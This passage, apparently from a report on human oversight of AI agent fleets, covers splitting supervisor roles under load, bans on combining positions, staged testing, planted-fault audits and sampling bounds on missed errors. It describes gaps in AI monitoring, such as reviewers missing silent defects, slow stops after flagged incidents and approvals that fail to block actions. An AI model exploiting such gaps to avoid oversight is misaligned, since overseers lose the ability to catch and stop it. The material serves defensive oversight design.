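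The Überlingen collision came about 20 minutes after the second controller left, but the controller in Washington had been at his position for 80 minutes, so the two accidents don't settle whether a recent change or a long spell is the greater risk. Homendy cites a simulator experiment in which people who had been working for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice two aircraft at the same height on the same path. A company can learn which risk is greater among its own staff by recording, with each error, how long the person had been in the position and how long ago roles were last split or combined.

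### Splitting early, splitting late or pausing agents

Suppose one person has both roles in Area 2, and the area's load rises from 50% to 100% over an hour, starting at 10:00. That person's workload passes 40 minutes of work per hour at 10:04 and reaches the full 60 at 10:36. If it takes ten minutes to fetch and brief a second person, the supervisor must begin at 09:54 to have them ready by 10:04. Nothing on the screen has changed by then, so waiting until the first person looks busy would be too late.

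| Choice | Cost in the example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Split early | Half an hour of one person's time if the split comes half an hour too soon | Whenever the forecast shows a rise |
| Split late | At full load, 15 minutes of unfinished work for each hour of delay | Only by mistake |
| Pause agents until staff arrive | All 20 refund agents, or 9 of the 10 infrastructure agents, stop | For a rise that nobody forecast |

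The effects of a late split last longer than the 15 minutes. Once the pair is in place, the two people together have only three spare minutes an hour within the working limit, so they would need five hours to clear the backlog. They could clear it in under half an hour by using all their slack, but then nobody would be watching the live work.

Pausing agents gives the overloaded person time to brief a colleague properly. Some infrastructure agents may be partway through a change, so the supervisor should pause the refund agents first, unless refunds are due.

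The person doing the work must also be able to ask for a split without giving reasons. The controller in Washington waited because the traffic eased for a moment. Under the proposed rule, a request stands until the forecast shows two quiet hours, even if many agents have just finished.

### When the supervisor must not combine

Some situations call for two people even when the load is almost nothing.

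| Condition | Why the positions stay separate | When the ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| An open incident or an unexplained alarm | One person can't investigate it and watch everything else | Staff know the cause, and the fleet has run normally for an hour |
| A new model version or wider permissions | Earlier load figures may no longer apply | After a week of normal records |
| An irreversible change that could do large harm | The person watching may need someone else to call other areas | Staff have confirmed the result |
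| Missing qualifications | Nobody on duty can supervise all the merged fleets | A qualified person arrives |
| Work on alarms, logs, phones or stop controls | The tools that would help a lone supervisor may fail | Staff have tested them again |
| An unfinished handoff between areas | The briefing could leave its owner unclear | The receiving area has accepted it |
| No standby within reach | Nobody could help in a second emergency | A standby confirms they are ready |

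These bans would have applied to the illustrative upgrade of the refund database, which began at 22:30. The night schedule starts at 22:00, but the supervisor would have kept both the planner and the executive in Area 2 until the upgrade was over. A person working alone might have missed the call to the refund area that led the executive to go back to the old database.

Bans like these can weaken over time. Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, traces changes to the Washington tower's rule on its helicopter position. Under the 2016 wording, the position "must be open". By 2023 it "must normally" be separate, and by 2024 it "should normally" be. Staff came to interpret the softer wording in different ways. The company should keep the word "must" in its own list and let the watch supervisor make an exception only with a written reason. A manager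 should count the exceptions every month. If the same ban repeatedly needs exceptions, the company needs either another person on the affected shift or a better rule.

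## Testing whether the oversight works

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole scheme, in which planners and executives supervise AI agents across agreed boundaries and combine or split positions as the load changes. The existing evidence covers only individual parts of it. Long and colleagues tested tools for one person supervising several coding agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how 17 developers oversee agents, but 12 of them worked at one company, and their tasks were small enough that watching an agent live was optional. Turan's fatigue model is a simulation, Tiered Agentic Oversight leaves most of the reviewing to AI, and the European trials of shared planners involved aircraft rather than AI agents.

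Even less evidence exists about staff who review what automatic monitors flag. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report that their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real records of agents' work. They know of no comparable public test of the people who review the flags. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers comes close, but they were approving commands from a coding agent they were using themselves.

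Good results for each part would not prove that the whole scheme works. A planner might screen quickly and accurately when tested alone, but send packages that the executive takes too long to understand. Reid and colleagues warn that agents, similarly, can each pass their own tests and still fail once they interact. They advise organisations to test the complete system, and it makes sense to test the people supervising it as a team too.

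### Four stages of testing

The proposed sequence starts with tests that cannot harm live systems and gives the new team real authority only at the end.

1. **Replay past work.** The company mixes old items that contained faults with ordinary ones. Reid and colleagues suggest first establishing the right answers through a review with enough time and resources, then comparing them with what staff catch under a normal workload. The difference shows which faults slip through when people are busy. Replay mainly tests the planner, because an agent in an old record can't respond to a new instruction.
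2. **Simulate peak hours and emergencies.** Agents work on copies of the company's systems at the full peak rate, which is 60 items an hour in the example. Testers then introduce problems. Reid and colleagues list helper agents that become unavailable, corrupted intermediate results, late responses and tools that contradict each other. The testers should also switch off alarms and phone lines, as the Zurich controller lost both, and make two fleets fail at once while one person is on duty. The team has to hand work over and split positions during the exercise.
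3. **Run beside the existing oversight.** The new team sees live items, but its decisions have no effect. When it disagrees with the existing reviewers, a third person judges the item without knowing who made which decision. This stage needs two sets of staff. It also misses any fault that both teams overlook, and can't show what would have happened if the new team had paused an agent.
4. **Deploy with limited permissions.** The new team takes charge of one kind of action, such as refunds under 20 euros with a ten-minute hold. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening authority one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence about another. A thousand correct refunds say little about whether the team can supervise a database upgrade.

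Before each increase in an agent's authority, someone should reject a harmless test action and confirm that the agent cannot carry it out. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action.

The company should also decide in advance which results or changes would require it to go back a stage. For example, when it introduces a new model version, it could return the affected fleet to the third stage for a week and keep the old permissions in force.

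### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults missed, by role | Faults the planner cleared; faults the executive approved or failed to stop | The executive can't catch an item that never arrives, so each role needs its own total |
| Time to effective intervention | From the first harmful action until the log shows that the agent and its helpers have stopped | An average conceals the slowest cases, which may do the most harm |
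| Wrongful stops | Pauses, stops and returns that a later review finds unnecessary | Some looked reasonable with the information available then |
| Queue length | Items waiting, and the age of the oldest, every minute | An hourly average smooths out bursts |
| Unaccepted handoffs | Work that one area has marked as transferred but the other has not accepted | An area may accept work and then ignore it |
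| Load by person | Minutes of recorded work per hour | Time spent watching and talking may leave no record |

The team's results need to be read together. A planner could miss nothing by escalating everything, but the queue would grow. An executive could intervene quickly by stopping agents at the first odd sign, but more of those stops would be wrongful.

Time to intervention must be measured until the agent has stopped. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Measuring only until the reviewer opened the alert would have given at most 18 minutes.

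The same records can show when a team is running out of capacity. Anthropic's staff manually review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. At that rate, they would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a single incident. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but only a simulation would show how much faster.

### Why approvals and quiet weeks prove little

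A high approval rate could mean the agents are doing good work or the reviewers have stopped reading. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of how teams divide work, includes a small study in which one person worked with two agents. Half of those sessions took three minutes or less, and the typical person took two recorded actions. The work received a pass in 16 of the 17 sessions, although an automatic grader gave it an average score of only 79%. Teams of three people typically took 26 minutes and 39 actions, but they had more people and no agents, so the study doesn't show that their review was better.

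Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the visible checks did not catch. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

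Tracking on-screen activity doesn't help much either. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, but typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two groups. Successful participants also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though they presumably spent some of that time repairing the code.

Most participants were programmers of intermediate skill, so professional reviewers might do better. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds elsewhere, a company choosing reviewers should put knowledge of the work ahead of experience with agents.

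A period without incidents is weak evidence that oversight works, because serious faults may be rare. Suppose the illustrative company's agents make one serious fault in every 5,000 items. The three fleets submit 480 items in an eight-hour peak period, so ten such days would produce about one serious fault. There is a 38% chance that they would produce none, in which case even a reviewer who approved everything would get through two working weeks without an incident.

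### Planted faults

A planted fault is a test item containing an error the company knows about, so the company can count misses directly. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted faults that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They cite two American precedents. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

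The illustrative company could add one planted fault an hour to its 60 real items, which would give it 60 planted faults in about eight peak days. If the planners cleared 12 of those faults, their measured miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 32%. If the company planted faults only on its busiest day each week, it would take about two months to get an estimate with this much uncertainty.

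Some planted faults should appear in plans, where the planner can catch them. Others should reach the executive in an escalation package with a recommendation to go ahead, or appear only after a test agent starts work. Software must prevent any planted action from affecting a live system, even if both the planner and the executive approve it. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted faults so that staff don't spend hours investigating one as a real incident.

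The choice of planted faults can affect the result more than the reviewers' skill does. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. A company could make its oversight look excellent by planting obvious errors. It should draw the faults from its own near misses and keep the mix similar from month to month, so that a change in the miss rate reflects a change in the reviewing.

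Tests like this probably overstate how well people perform because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Finding a fault may also make people more alert for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop may be partly chance. The result is still a good reason to space planted faults irregularly, since a second fault soon after the first would test people while they are unusually alert.

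### Re-reviewing a random sample

Planted faults show what share of errors reviewers miss, but the number of real errors that get through also depends on how often agents make them. To estimate that number, someone other than the planner should re-review a random sample of cleared items without seeing the planner's reasons.

Neither method can replace the other. In Jarmak's example, 1,000 items contain 20 defects, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two. Missing one of them would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

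Suppose the company re-reviews 300 cleared items and finds no serious fault. If the true share of faulty items is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.99%

A clean sample of 300 items is still compatible with a serious fault in about 1% of cleared items. In the example, the planners clear 48 items per peak hour, or 384 in eight hours, so they could be missing about four serious faults in that time. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the sample can't establish that. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean items.

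The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- **The sample is random.** Every cleared item must have the same chance of selection. If staff skip long items because they take too much time, the bound doesn't cover them.
- **The items are independent.** Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. Suppose the company takes ten items from each of 30 days, and the faults within a day have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then worth only about 158 independent items, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%.
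- **The re-reviewers recognise every serious fault.** If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 2%, or eight faults per peak period. If they did no better than the participants who fixed 39% of silent defects, it would be about ten.
- **Conditions stay the same.** A sample from before a model update says little about the weeks after it.

The company can check the third assumption by planting known faults in the re-reviewers' sample. It should count these separately, because they are not part of the random sample.

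A single bound for all three fleets can also hide errors in the riskiest work. Infrastructure accounts for only three of the 48 items cleared each hour, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 19 infrastructure items. If all 19 were clean, the upper bound for that fleet would be about 15%. The company should sample each fleet separately. It could re-review all 24 infrastructure items cleared in an eight-hour peak, which would take a little over three hours at the eight minutes allowed for a decision. At that rate, collecting 300 infrastructure items would take about 13 peak periods.

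### An example from simulated air traffic control

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a carefully designed test, though it examined AI agents that control aircraft, not people who supervise agents. The researchers adapted the exam that NATS, a British air traffic control company, gives its trainees. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises but could not see the final ones in advance. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises. Instructors watched, graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. A separate assessor read all their reports and decided whether the agent was satisfactory.

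The researchers also checked whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each run in a mix of 19 by human trainees and AI agents. The average correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean they ranked every run in the same order. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, and instructors agreed about as consistently on agents as on trainees. But at 0.59, a grade can still depend considerably on which instructor gives it, so a company should use at least two scorers.

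The safety results show why a test should examine how people work as well as what goes wrong. Neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, yet the assessor graded both unsatisfactory on safety. Their instructions, unlike IVB995's clearance to FL 340, had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart if the weather changed or a pilot responded slowly. One agent later improved to satisfactory on controlling, planning and coordination but still failed on safety.

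People scoring a planner and an executive could apply the same standard. If the planner cleared a database change without checking the backup, the scorers should record a fault even if the change went well.

### A trial of pairs against pooled generalists

It is still an open question whether paired roles work better than a pool of the same number of generalists. Robotics researchers have compared dividing robots between two operators with having both operators share them all. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), operators with 12 robots each searched slightly larger areas than operators who shared all 24, but found no more victims. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) made a similar comparison and found no clear advantage for either arrangement.

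Pooling may make the work feel easier. *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) reports an experiment with 24 two-person teams, in which people who shared their robots reported a lower workload and communicated more. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) calculates that one team supervising vehicles across three counties would need fewer people than three separate teams. This result comes from a model without human participants, and none of the robot experiments gave one operator the job of looking ahead for the other.

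The proposed trial would use teams of four people, each qualified on all three illustrative fleets. A team would work either as two pairs, one in each area, or as a pool. In the pool, anyone without an open item would watch live work, so that the setup itself doesn't cause the pool to neglect that job.

Each team would work both as pairs and as a pool, at half load and at full peak load, in four two-hour sessions. Half the teams would start as pairs and half as a pool, because people may improve with practice or tire during the trial. All teams would practise both arrangements before scoring begins. Each session would use a different set of agent tasks of similar difficulty, so nobody meets the same fault twice. Across the teams, each set would appear equally often under each arrangement and load.

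Every session would contain six planted faults, some visible in plans and others only in live work. Two scorers would independently judge a log of what the team cleared, changed and stopped, with names, roles and conversations removed. They would not know whether they were scoring a pair or a pool. The company would measure queues and load automatically.

A small trial could detect only a large difference. If pairs miss 15% of planted faults and pools miss 25%, a trial would need about 250 faults in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each team meets 12 faults per arrangement, so that would take 21 teams, or 84 people. If pools missed 40%, four teams would be enough. These estimates treat the faults as independent, and strong differences between teams or tasks could change them. The larger trial is probably beyond one company,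 but several companies could run the same sessions and combine their results.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Pairs miss fewer serious faults and intervene at least as fast, without more wrongful stops | Paired roles |
| The pool misses no more faults and has shorter queues | Pooled generalists |
| Pairs do better at full load, and the pool does at least as well at half load | Pairing at busy times and combining roles at quiet ones |
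| Pairs miss fewer faults but let dangerous queues build up | Neither; the company should rebalance the pairs and test again |
| The difference is small and the range of uncertainty is wide | Neither; the trial needs more teams |

The company should decide what differences it will accept before anyone sees the results. For example, it might accept a pool that misses up to two percentage points more faults if its longest wait is half as long. Testing for such a narrow margin would require a far larger trial.

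Unlike the pool, the pairs divide planning from executing and keep each person on the same fleets. If the pairs did better, the company could find out which difference mattered by adding a third arrangement, in which two generalists share each area. If those generalists did as well as the pairs, the company could keep the area boundaries and let each person do both jobs.
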